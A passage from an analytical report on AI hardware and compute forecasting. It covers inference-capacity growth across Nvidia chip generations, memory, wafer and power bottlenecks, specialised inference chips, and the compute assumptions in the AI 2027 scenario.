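The comparison also depends on the precision of the weights. Hopper lacks Blackwell's circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, but a Hopper GPU can still store weights at 4 bits and convert them before use. If the operator of the H200s kept the weights at 8 bits instead, each GPU would have 16 gigabytes left for caches, and the rack's advantage in cache space would be almost eighteenfold. The generational gain therefore depends heavily on the model and on how the operator runs it.

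Artificial Analysis, an independent company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, measures how many coding agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Its first results also show a large improvement from Hopper to Blackwell, with a further advantage for rack-scale systems.

### How reliable the 4.6-fold estimate is

Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 4.2-fold to 5.1-fold for the year's growth. That range covers only uncertainty about how many chips companies shipped and which hardware they bought, so it is narrower than the uncertainty about inference capacity. The index measures what the hardware could do in principle and does not account for how mature the software is. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that when Epoch AI checked its model against Kimi K3, a large open model, the GB300's actual throughput was about half the modelled figure.

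If every chip falls short by half, the growth rate doesn't change. But if the shortfall affects only Blackwell, the 2026 total in the table drops from 4.6 to 2.9. Growth would then be between threefold and fourfold, depending on how many Blackwell chips were already in the 2025 stock. At threefold, most of the gap with arithmetic growth would disappear. A similar check on Hopper would show which case is closer to the truth.

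The index could also be too low for Blackwell. NVIDIA reports that on the Artificial Analysis benchmark, the GB300 system served up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200. A GB300 draws more power than an H200, so the gap per chip would be larger. The 20-fold figure is the manufacturer's best case, with one model and one speed requirement. But the benchmark's contexts average about 27,000 tokens, a tenth of the length Li assumed, so large generational gains don't seem to require extremely long contexts.

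Epoch AI expects growth in agentic capacity to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. Epoch AI finds that the arithmetic speed of new chips grows 2.5-fold a year, so using the 3.3-fold figure reduces the annual gap between growth in agentic capacity and growth in arithmetic speed from a factor of 1.8 to about 1.3.

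The next generation should also bring a smaller gain. In Epoch AI's model, the gain from the GB300 to Nvidia's Vera Rubin VR200 is about 2.2-fold, compared with eightfold from the H200 to the GB300. The move from eight-GPU servers to 72-GPU racks looks like a one-time gain, since Vera Rubin racks also hold 72 GPUs. A forecaster who extrapolated 4.6-fold growth for several years would treat that gain as a permanent trend.

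Inference capacity can grow faster than standard measures suggest and still be scarce. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI warns of a coming compute shortage, particularly for the long-context work that agents do.

### The case for modelling each architecture separately

Farhan Shafiq, an engineer who has worked on performance modelling, and Katherine Biewer, a compute governance researcher, make a broader argument than Li's. They wrote in 2026 that no single number will describe the growth of compute once chip designs diverge, and that forecasters should model each type of chip separately.

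Proponents of this view first object that operators get much less than peak speed from their chips. Well-optimised workloads typically achieve 35% to 50% of peak arithmetic speed, and others as little as 10% to 20%. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its Llama 3.1 405B model.

This is a serious problem for estimating the level of useful compute, but less so for estimating its growth. If utilisation stays at 40%, the peak figure is always 2.5 times too high, but the growth rate is right. If better software raises utilisation from 40% to 50%, useful compute rises by a quarter, equal to about three months of growth at 2.5-fold a year. Utilisation can't pass 100%, so these gains have a limit. There is more room for improvement in decode than in training, because decode leaves much of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

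Utilisation is also an unreliable measure of output. A GPU serving many agents may delete one agent's cache to make room for another's, then recompute it when the first agent resumes. WEKA's *New Research Challenges GPU Utilization as Measure of Inference Infrastructure* (2026) describes a GPU in this state as fully utilised but unproductive. WEKA has a commercial interest in this point because it sells storage for AI data centres, but repeating work does keep a chip busy without increasing its output.

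### Disaggregated inference

Shafiq and Biewer's main example of a gain that peak figures miss is disaggregated inference, in which prefill and decode run on different chips. The prefill chip sends the finished KV cache over a network to the decode chip. Nvidia adopted this arrangement for its Rubin CPX platform, announced in September 2025.

The same peak figures can yield different amounts of output. In a simplified example, two identical chips each have two units of arithmetic speed and two units of bandwidth, and work on one phase at a time. If a request needs one unit of arithmetic for prefill and one unit of bandwidth for decode, each chip spends half a second on each phase, so the two chips together finish two requests a second.

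We can replace them with a prefill chip that has three units of arithmetic speed and one of bandwidth, and a decode chip that has the reverse. The totals stay the same, but the new pair finishes three requests a second because each chip does only the work that suits it. Someone counting total arithmetic speed, or even both totals, would record no improvement.

The gain depends on the mix of work. If each request needed four units of bandwidth for decode, the specialised pair would finish 0.75 requests a second, slightly fewer than the 0.8 from the identical chips, because the prefill chip would be idle most of the time. The cache must also be sent between the specialised chips, which would take almost half a second for Llama 3 70B's 43-gigabyte cache for 128,000 tokens over a 100-gigabyte-a-second link. Operators can get part of the gain without new hardware by mixing prefill and decode on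 one ordinary chip, so that one phase uses the arithmetic units while the other uses the memory.

Disaggregation doesn't require specialised chips either. An operator can assign some GPUs in a rack to prefill and others to decode, and Artificial Analysis attributes part of the rack-scale advantage in its tests to this technique. Specialised chips add to the gain when each phase runs on hardware built for it.

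### Comparing operations and bandwidth across designs

Shafiq and Biewer also argue that a FLOP is no longer the same unit on every chip. Number formats are the clearest case, because a 4-bit operation is less precise than a 16-bit one and needs far less circuitry. They also cite FuriosaAI's RNGD chip, which works on tensor contractions, a more general operation than the matrix multiplication that GPUs perform. They say a FLOP in a tensor contraction does more computation per unit of data. This example is less convincing, since a tensor contraction still consists of multiplications and additions. If the chip gets more done, it is probably because it moves less data per operation, which is a reason to measure data movement rather than a flaw in the FLOP itself.

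Total HBM bandwidth also understates inference capacity, because it leaves out chips such as Groq's LPU, which has no HBM. The LPU reads its built-in SRAM at 150 terabytes a second, several times the bandwidth of a Rubin GPU. Adding that figure to the total would overstate capacity, because each LPU can hold very little data.

Other designs fall between these types. The startup d-Matrix places the processor directly on top of layers of DRAM, the memory also used in HBM. According to HotHardware's *d-Matrix Claims 20x Bandwidth Density Over NVIDIA Rubin In New Chip*, each card in its Raptor design holds 32 gigabytes, far more than an SRAM chip but much less than a GPU. The company claims 20 times Rubin's bandwidth per unit of area, though it doesn't seem to have demonstrated this live yet.

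Shafiq and Biewer propose to replace the single trend with a profile of each architecture, covering its design, development, manufacture and deployment. For each one, they would identify what limits its growth, follow the work aimed at removing that limit, and model what would happen if that work succeeded. They suggest that Cerebras is limited partly by TSMC's ability to produce wafer-scale connections in volume, and Groq by the density and cost of SRAM. For GPUs, they emphasise low utilisation. They would also model AI-assisted chip design, which could remove several of these limits sooner.

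The framework is at an early stage, and Shafiq and Biewer have not yet published a detailed method or any forecasts from it. It would need data that companies rarely release, such as manufacturing yields and how heavily deployed chips are used. Max Hawkins, a researcher at Georgia Tech, told them that covering the whole field in depth would quickly exhaust their resources. He suggested a narrower focus, but said he would like someone to maintain a regularly updated description of the field.

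### Measuring work in bits

Hawkins prefers a single measure for all hardware, based on information theory. He defines the work of a computation as the number of bits of uncertainty about its output that it resolves. For example, suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, and each operation does 0.81 bits of work. If one input is always 0, the output is known in advance and the operation does no work.

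This definition handles differences in numerical precision well. US export controls use a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A 64-bit operation therefore counts sixteen times as much as a 4-bit one. Hawkins argues that if a program's inputs could all fit in 4 bits, running it on 64-bit circuits shouldn't count as sixteen times the work.

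In Hawkins's scheme, a chip's specification would list its channel capacity, the most information it could process per second, and operators would measure the work the chip actually does while running a program. He says the accounting would be the same for an SRAM chip, since only the location, size and speed of its memory differ.

For forecasting, though, this has the same problem as before, because channel capacity is another theoretical peak. A forecaster could calculate it from sales figures but would still have to guess the actual work done, which only the operator has the data to measure. Bits of work also don't correspond to useful output, since a GPU that recomputes a deleted cache would appear to do the work again. Li's index is less general, but it estimates the number of agents that the available chips can run, which a forecaster can use directly.

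### How soon a single trend would fail

Shafiq and Biewer concede that GPU-based designs will probably remain dominant until 2028, so extrapolating from them may not cause large errors before then. They expect the errors to grow in longer forecasts, as other designs take a larger share of the market.

Li's finding complicates that concession, because the gap between arithmetic and inference capacity opened within a single company's product line while GPUs were dominant. Until 2028, the choice of measure may therefore matter more than the variety of chips. Arithmetic speed is still suitable for forecasting the compute-bound parts of training, but something closer to Li's index is better for estimating how many agents the world can run or how many long rollouts a laboratory can generate.

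Specialised inference chips would change such an estimate only if they made up a substantial share of purchases. If they accounted for 10% of spending and delivered three times as much inference per dollar as other chips, the capacity added that year would be 20% higher. Newly added agentic capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, a rate at which a 20% increase takes less than two months.

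## The view that memory, manufacturing and power set the pace

A chip that triples inference per dollar adds capacity only if factories can make it and data centres can power it. Almost every AI chip needs a processor from a leading-edge foundry, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and advanced packaging to join the two. On this view, the scarcest of these inputs determines how fast compute grows, and a better design helps only if it gets more computation from that input.

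### How one scarce input limits output

The argument treats chip production as a recipe with fixed proportions:

*chips per year = the smallest of (wafers ÷ wafers per chip), (packaging ÷ packaging per chip) and (HBM ÷ HBM per chip)*

Suppose memory makers deliver enough HBM for 1 million chips a year, and foundries deliver enough wafers for 1.5 million. Halving the silicon in each chip would not raise output, because there is still HBM for only 1 million. If a redesign instead let each chip do the same work with a third less HBM, output would rise to 1.5 million. Saving more memory than that would add no chips, because all the wafers would already be in use.

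Chips draw electricity for as long as they run, so power limits how many chips, old and new, can run at once, whereas manufacturing limits how many are added each year. An operator short of power can therefore gain computing capacity by replacing old chips with more efficient ones, even if the number of chips stays the same.

### Wafers and packaging

Packaging ran short first, in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Most leading AI chips use a TSMC packaging process called CoWoS, which places the processor and its memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's CoWoS capacity grew from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The shortage eased during 2025, but TSMC still described demand for CoWoS as strong in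 October 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

Leading-edge wafers have been easier to get than packaging or memory. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of its 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers. Phones, PCs and networking equipment used most of the rest, so AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding other buyers.

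That slack won't last if AI chip production keeps growing much faster than foundry capacity. For example, if AI's use of these wafers doubled every year while total supply grew 25%, AI's share would rise from 12% in 2025 to 49% in 2028 and 79% in 2029. Epoch AI expects advanced wafers to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years, partly because Nvidia's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

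TSMC is spending heavily in response. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that in January 2026 TSMC planned to invest up to $56 billion that year, and by October the plan was $60 billion to $64 billion. 張 (2026), in *台積電法說會*, counts nearly 25 construction projects and gives an average analyst forecast of $75 billion for 2027. New factories take time, though. According to 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), TSMC expects to start volume production at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027 and at an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028. It also expects to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

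### High-bandwidth memory

HBM replaced packaging as the main bottleneck in 2025. One reason was that newer chips, such as Nvidia's B300, carry much more of it.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The processor silicon accounted for 13% and packaging for 15%. Because prices and volumes are uncertain, memory's share could be from 54% to 73%. Total spending on components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

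On these shares, halving the cost of the processor silicon would cut component costs by 6% or 7%, while halving the cost of the memory would cut them by 32%. The effect on the price buyers pay would be much smaller. According to an estimate in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, a B200 costs Nvidia around $6,400 to produce, half of it for memory. Buyers pay about $37,000, so halving the memory cost would save $1,600, or 4% of the price. The stronger reason to use less HBM is that nobody can buy enough of it.

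Late-2026 evidence of the shortage comes mainly from SK hynix. Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026) cites Nomura figures that give the company almost half the HBM market. In October, SK hynix (2026) announced an 80% operating margin and said it expected memory demand to exceed supply through 2030. It told analysts that its output of HBM and ordinary DRAM was "effectively sold out" through 2029, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply.

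SK hynix's customers have paid deposits on five-year contracts that already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The company has an interest in making the shortage sound long while it negotiates these contracts, but the deposits suggest that its customers also expect the shortage to last. Rising prices are further evidence of a shortage. Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026) reports that the company's DRAM prices rose by a percentage in the high twenties in a single quarter.

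Supply is responding slowly. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix expects suppliers to be able to meet only about 25% more DRAM demand in 2027. HBM is a form of DRAM, so its supply can grow much faster than that only by taking factory capacity from other memory. TSMC warned in October that rising component prices were already hurting sales of consumer electronics, according to *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (聯合新聞網, 2026).

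SK hynix also wants to avoid overbuilding. *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026) describes the company's plan to construct new factory buildings early but install equipment in stages, as demand requires. This makes a glut less likely, but it also means high prices won't bring new supply as fast as they otherwise might.

### Electricity and money

Power hasn't yet stopped the largest AI companies from growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the low double digits in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year, down from about threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

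Whether electricity will become the main limit is disputed. Epoch AI has argued that power is less of a bottleneck in America than people think, and it finds that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. SK hynix's finance chief forecast in October that the power capacity secured by cloud companies would more than double in 2027, while their capital spending would rise by over 60%. If he is right, power will grow faster than the budgets for filling data centres with chips. His forecast covers the whole industry, however, and a particular site can still wait a long time for a grid connection.

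Those budgets could become the limit. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In June 2026, their combined capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, they would have to borrow, raise outside money, draw on savings or slow down.

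### How fast capacity and demand are growing

Despite the shortages, Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, the 2.5-fold annual growth described earlier. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The total stock has grown faster, at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but it can't outgrow its additions indefinitely. If additions keep growing at their present rate, the stock's growth will also slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

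Much of this growth comes from making more chips. TSMC's packaging capacity grew about 1.9-fold during 2025. If added compute grew 2.5-fold, compute per packaged wafer rose only about 1.3-fold, close to the efficiency gain in AI 2027's production model. The dates don't match exactly, but the comparison supports the view that expanding production has mattered more than improving chip design.

In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026, Epoch AI compared the supply of inference with demand. To estimate supply, it modelled how many tokens per second the world's GB200 and GB300 GPUs could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. These GPUs made up about 40% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025.

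For each phase of inference, the model uses the time for arithmetic or for moving data, whichever is longer. It also assumes that operators mix prefill and decode on the same chips. With 8,000 tokens of input, a rack of 72 GPUs gains from each added user until it has about 870 users. With 25,000 tokens, the gains stop at about 130 users.

Epoch AI calibrated the model against 111 real test runs, which suggested that systems achieve about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth. For requests that each produce 1,000 tokens of output, it arrived at these estimates:

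| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second, all GB200 and GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI expects this supply to grow 3.4-fold a year. Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes has been growing about tenfold a year, as has the worldwide total estimated by Exponential View, a technology newsletter. Epoch AI also estimates that if the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

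If demand grows tenfold a year from that range, and supply grows 3.4-fold a year from the 6 billion available at medium input lengths, demand will overtake supply between about five months and three years after the end of 2025. The price of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests the earlier dates are closer to right. Tripling the output of every chip in the world at once would delay the crossing by only about a year.

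These growth rates may not hold. The technology analyst Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, attributes the shortage of early 2026 to a single use, software development, and notes that a trillion dollars or more of data centre spending is still to come. But on Epoch AI's upper estimate, software engineers alone would need eight times what these GPUs can supply at the longest input length, so one use could be enough to keep demand above supply. A more serious weakness is that token counts include tokens from small and large models equally. If small models account for most of the tenfold growth, demand for scarce hardware is growing more slowly than token counts.

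### Why custom chips and GPUs displace each other

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium depend on the same supply chain as Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts the processors, HBM and packaging for all of them against the same world supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in October that every AI company was working with TSMC and that any design they chose would need leading-edge manufacturing.

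When supply is tight, a successful custom chip partly replaces GPUs that suppliers would otherwise have made. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because HBM was scarce, much of the memory in the extra TPUs would probably otherwise have gone into other chips. A forecaster who added those TPUs to an unchanged projection for Nvidia would overestimate total compute.

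Replacing GPUs with custom chips still raises capacity if the custom chips make better use of the scarce input. Suppose HBM is the limit and a custom chip serves 20% more tokens per gigabyte of HBM than a GPU. If 30% of the HBM supply goes to the custom chip, total output rises by 6%. Any advantage the chip has in arithmetic speed or cost doesn't change this figure.

### Getting more work out of scarce memory

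Output per gigabyte of HBM can change a great deal, which weakens the scarce-input argument. In Epoch AI's index, the GB300 has eight times the H200's modelled output with only twice the memory, so its output per gigabyte is about four times as high, or twice as high if it delivers only half its modelled output. HBM supply therefore limits chip production much more tightly than token production.

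Designers are also adjusting to the shortage. SK hynix says some customers are moving from HBM stacks with twelve layers of memory to stacks with eight. The same number of layers then makes 50% more stacks, so customers can build more processors. Each stack holds less, but denser layers in the next generation will make up much of the difference.

Changes to the models can also reduce the need for memory. According to Epoch AI's figures, Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes of KV cache per token at 8-bit precision, roughly a fifth of what Llama 3 70B would need at the same precision. These savings require no new manufacturing because they apply to chips that operators already own.

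Chip designers can also avoid HBM altogether. Some designs use other DRAM, such as d-Matrix's stacked memory, but SK hynix says its ordinary DRAM is sold out as well. SRAM-based chips can hold the model without any DRAM, but they need far more leading-edge silicon.

### The wafer cost of SRAM

A hypothetical model with 10 trillion weights would occupy 5 terabytes at 4 bits per weight. Cerebras's wafer-scale chip has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so one copy of the model would need 114 chips, each made from a whole wafer. Seven future GPU packages with 768 gigabytes of HBM each could hold the same weights. If each package contained four processors of the largest size that chipmakers normally print, the seven would use 28 processors, about half of the roughly 60 that a wafer yields before defects.

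| | Wafer-scale chips with SRAM | Packages with HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory per unit | 44 GB | 768 GB |
| Units needed for the weights | 114 | 7 |
| Leading-edge wafers used | 114 | about 0.5 |
| Memory left for KV caches | 16 GB | 376 GB |
| Requests of 128,000 tokens that fit | 3 | 83 |

The last row uses Kimi K2.6's small cache, and a model ten times the size would probably need a larger one. HBM also uses wafers, but they come from the memory makers' own factories.

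Holding a thousand copies of the model in SRAM on wafer-scale chips would take 114,000 wafers. That is about 3.4% of the world's advanced wafer supply in 2025, and more than a quarter of what the four big AI chip designers used that year. Holding the same copies in HBM would take the memory of about 19,000 B300s. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million GB300 GPUs, each with as much memory as a B300. Moving the copies from HBM to SRAM would therefore use many wafers to free little HBM.

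Wafer-scale chips can partly compensate for their smaller memory by generating each user's text much faster, which frees memory sooner for the next request. But a wafer made into these HBM packages comes with about 11.5 terabytes of memory, some 260 times as much as the wafer-scale chip has. If memory capacity limits the number of users, and the HBM system gives each of them 35 tokens a second (the minimum Epoch AI assumes they will accept), the wafer-scale system would have to deliver about 9,000 tokens a second per user to match the HBM system's total output per wafer.

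SRAM compares much better for small models and short inputs. A model with 70 billion weights takes 35 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight and fits on one wafer-scale chip. Customers may also pay extra for speed. So SRAM can reduce some of the demand for HBM while wafers are available, but it is a poor way to run very large models with long contexts for many users.

### More tokens from the same power

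If electricity is the limit, a more efficient chip raises maximum output, since *tokens per second = power ÷ energy per token*. The size of the increase also depends on how much energy the rest of the data centre uses. Epoch AI estimates that GPUs use about 40% of the power in an AI data centre, with the rest going to other equipment and to losses. If a new chip halved the accelerator's energy per token and the other energy per token stayed the same, the total would fall by 20%, and the site could produce 25% more tokens. If the other energy per token also halved, output would double.

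More efficient chips can make computing capacity grow faster than power capacity. OpenAI's power capacity rose 9.5-fold between 2023 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity rose 17-fold, so compute per watt grew about 1.8-fold. Epoch AI derived the computing figures from power and chip specifications, so the 1.8-fold gain is in what the chips could do at peak speed. Actual gains in tokens per joule may have been larger or smaller.

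### Which limit applies now, and which by 2030

HBM is the tightest constraint in late 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to remain so through 2027. During this period, the most valuable designs produce more tokens per gigabyte of HBM or run suitable models without it. A specialised chip that carries as much HBM as a GPU and uses it no more efficiently would add little to world capacity, however cheap it was.

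Leading-edge wafers will probably also become a tight constraint between 2028 and 2030. AI will be using a much larger share of them, leaving fewer other buyers to outbid, although TSMC's new factories will start to add supply in 2028. SK hynix expects memory to stay scarce through 2030. If wafers become scarcer than HBM, the advantage of SRAM-based designs shrinks or disappears, and output per unit of silicon area becomes the most important measure of a chip.

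The case that power will be the main limit by then is weaker, but a power limit would favour specialised inference chips most, because operators could benefit from replacing old hardware as well as from adding new. If money runs short first, performance per dollar becomes the right measure again, and the same budget would buy more compute without a supplier's profit margin.

A limit on world production would also constrain the leading laboratories later than everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, their combined share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Their compute can grow faster than the world's, with or without a better chip, until there is no more for them to take from others.

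## The view that specialised chips change deployment more than arrival dates

On this view, inference chips affect how fast AI spreads more than when it arrives, because they mostly matter once a capable model exists. Even if suppliers could make all the inference chips that buyers want, researchers would still have to find the methods that make a model capable, and someone would have to train it. AI companies could then use the chips to run more copies of the model, run each copy faster, or charge less for its work.

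Nobody seems to have made this argument explicitly about specialised chips, but it follows from the structure of some forecasts and from the philosopher Toby Ord's work on what the first human-level systems will cost to run.

### Where the chips enter a forecast

In AI 2027, the leading company starts using its own inference chips too late to bring the "superhuman coder" milestone forward by much. Dean's compute forecast has the company training its Agent-2 model from April 2026 to March 2027 and reaching the milestone in the first quarter of 2027, the same year the chips come into use. The chips mainly help to run the automated researchers that follow. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the number of these researchers doubles and each runs almost twice as fast, while the estimated speed-up in AI research rises from 4-fold to 2,000-fold. Most of that increase must come from better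 researchers, since their number and speed grow far less.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It models research as many tasks, some of which only humans can do. Efficiency gains produce more AI labour from each unit of compute, while capability gains shrink the set of tasks that need a human. Because the tasks complement each other, extra AI labour is worth less and less as long as some tasks still need humans. A cheaper inference chip supplies more AI labour but does not reduce the number of human-only tasks.

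Forecasts of how many copies of an AI will run depend directly on the cost of inference. A developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats this as a major advantage of AI over human workers. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes Holden Karnofsky's estimate that the compute used to create the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's figure of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents. If each copy needed ten times as much inference compute, both numbers would fall tenfold, even if the model arrived on the same day.

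### Ord on the first deployment

Ord developed this last point in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). Developers can improve a model's answers by using more compute to train it or more compute to run it on each task. If they scale up the compute per task 100-fold, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace, which would give researchers and governments some time to study them before they spread.

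Specialised chips would work against both effects that Ord's essay describes, though the essay isn't about such chips. If new chips did six times as much inference for the same money, the number of copies would rise from 1% to 6% of its former level, and a system that cost $300 to do an hour's worth of human work would cost $50.

Other progress would soon have produced the same sixfold saving as the chip. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord's work, stresses how quickly the cost of reaching a given capability falls. At the rates Epoch AI has estimated, that cost falls sixfold in three to ten months. The chip would therefore let people afford the system three to ten months earlier, without changing when the system first exists.

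However, the two dates are not fully independent. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. If a company used a sixfold saving for longer thinking instead of more copies, the gain would equal that from about 3.5 times as much pre-training. A capability could then appear earlier, at least on tasks where long reasoning helps, such as mathematics and programming. But according to Forethought's essay, many techniques for longer thinking stop helping beyond some point.

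A lab can also use inference to train its next model. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network guided a search through thousands of possible continuations, and with this search the program played better than the network could alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search results, and repeated the cycle. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional without search, and far better than the best humans with it. If the same method worked for language models, cheaper inference could shorten timelines directly. Ord is unsure the method would work, because the gains might level off early or each round might take too long.

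Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* raises a related concern, that agents complete longer tasks only at a rapidly rising hourly cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes this. It compared the cost of AI work with the human cost of the same tasks and found that the ratio had not risen across successive frontier models. Even when it limited AI spending to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models could complete doubled about every three months. If this pattern continues, the first models able to do a job will usually be cheap enough to use straight away, and specialised chips will have less deployment delay to remove. Redwood Research adds that spending more on inference would extend the trend and "strictly shorten AI timelines", which contradicts the view that inference affects only deployment.

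### How AI 2027 counts its researchers

Section 4 of Dean's forecast estimates how many AI researchers an inference chip could run. The imagined 2027 chip has 720 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory, and costs $600,000. The R200 Ultra, his projection of Nvidia's 2027 GPU, has 19.2 terabytes a second and 768 gigabytes for $100,000. Per dollar, the inference chip therefore has about six times the bandwidth and about four times the memory. Part of the saving comes from the AI company designing the chip itself, which avoids a supplier's margin.

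The model has 10 trillion weights stored at 4 bits each, so it fills 5 terabytes. Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other uses, which leaves 11 terabytes for the KV caches of the AI researchers sharing the chip. Each researcher counts as one copy.

He assumes 20,000 tokens of context, 250 layers and 50,000 numbers per layer for both keys and values. At half a byte per number, the cache for one copy would be:

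*20,000 × 250 × 50,000 × 2 × 0.5 = 250 gigabytes*

Only 44 of these caches would fit. Dean gets 440 copies because, in a footnote, he divides the cache size by ten to account for attention heads that share keys and values, which leaves 25 gigabytes per cache. The chip then reads 16 terabytes of weights and caches per step. At 720 terabytes a second, it can complete 45 steps a second. A thousand chips can run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

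At the other extreme, ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies. Together they have 7,200 terabytes a second of bandwidth and read about 5.3 terabytes per step, so each copy produces roughly 1,350 tokens a second. A thousand chips arranged this way run 1,000 copies. Each copy is thirty times as fast, but total output falls by a factor of fifteen.

Both results are upper limits. If the chips achieved 30% of their bandwidth, as in the tests Epoch AI used to calibrate its inference model, the speeds would drop to about 14 and 400 tokens a second. The slow setting would also need almost all of the chip's peak 4-bit arithmetic speed. The fast setting leaves three microseconds for each of the model's 250 layers. Each layer requires several exchanges between chips, and at Erdil's figure of one microsecond per hop, these exchanges alone could take all of that time. Dean assumes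 the links between chips are good enough to avoid this delay.

The cache assumptions also look dated, with too much memory per token and too few tokens. A 25-gigabyte cache for 20,000 tokens is 1.25 megabytes per token, 36 times what Kimi K2.6 uses, even though that model stores its cache at twice the precision. But 20,000 tokens is short for an agent, and the workload in Li's index has 262,000. At that length, Kimi K2.6's cache would be about 9 gigabytes. A model with ten times as many weights would probably need more, so 25 gigabytes may be a reasonable guess.

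The chip's memory capacity is less certain. A footnote describes 360 stacks of HBM with 24 gigabytes each, which total only 8.6 terabytes. That would leave room for 73 copies per chip instead of 440. The 24-gigabyte figure is probably wrong, since the stacks in the R200 Ultra entry hold 64 gigabytes in sixteen layers, or 48 gigabytes in twelve. 360 twelve-layer stacks would hold 17.3 terabytes, close to the figure in the table.

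Dean then picks a setting between the two extremes. For the first quarter of 2027, he gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips. The same formula produces exactly this result if every four chips share one set of weights and serve 300 copies. By the last quarter, the company has 10,000 chips and a smaller model with 2 trillion weights, and the table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second.

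The forecast's summary instead has about a million copies at the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words a second, or 50 times human speed. At three-quarters of a word per token, the table's 430 tokens a second is only about 320 words, so the summary implies 2.6 times as much total output as the table. Ten thousand chips could produce that much only if each copy's cache were less than half the original 25 gigabytes, which is plausible for a model a fifth of the size.

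### The imagined chip and the hardware of late 2026

Hardware with the bandwidth and memory in this forecast already exists, but it costs more. A Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs has about 1,380 terabytes a second of bandwidth and 20.7 terabytes of memory, more of both than Dean's imagined chip. His chip would cost around $830 per terabyte a second of bandwidth, including the server. At Epoch AI's price of $43,000, Nvidia's B300 costs about $5,400 per terabyte a second, excluding the rest of the server. Custom chips that companies buy without Nvidia's margin should come closer to the forecast's price.

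Cerebras's wafer-scale chip has much cheaper bandwidth, providing 21,000 terabytes a second for an estimated $2 million to $3 million. But it has so little memory that holding one copy of the model's weights would take 114 chips, costing at least $228 million. Dean's chip avoids this problem by stacking HBM on top of its huge processor. No company appears to sell anything like it. The closest design described so far is d-Matrix's Raptor, which has far less memory.

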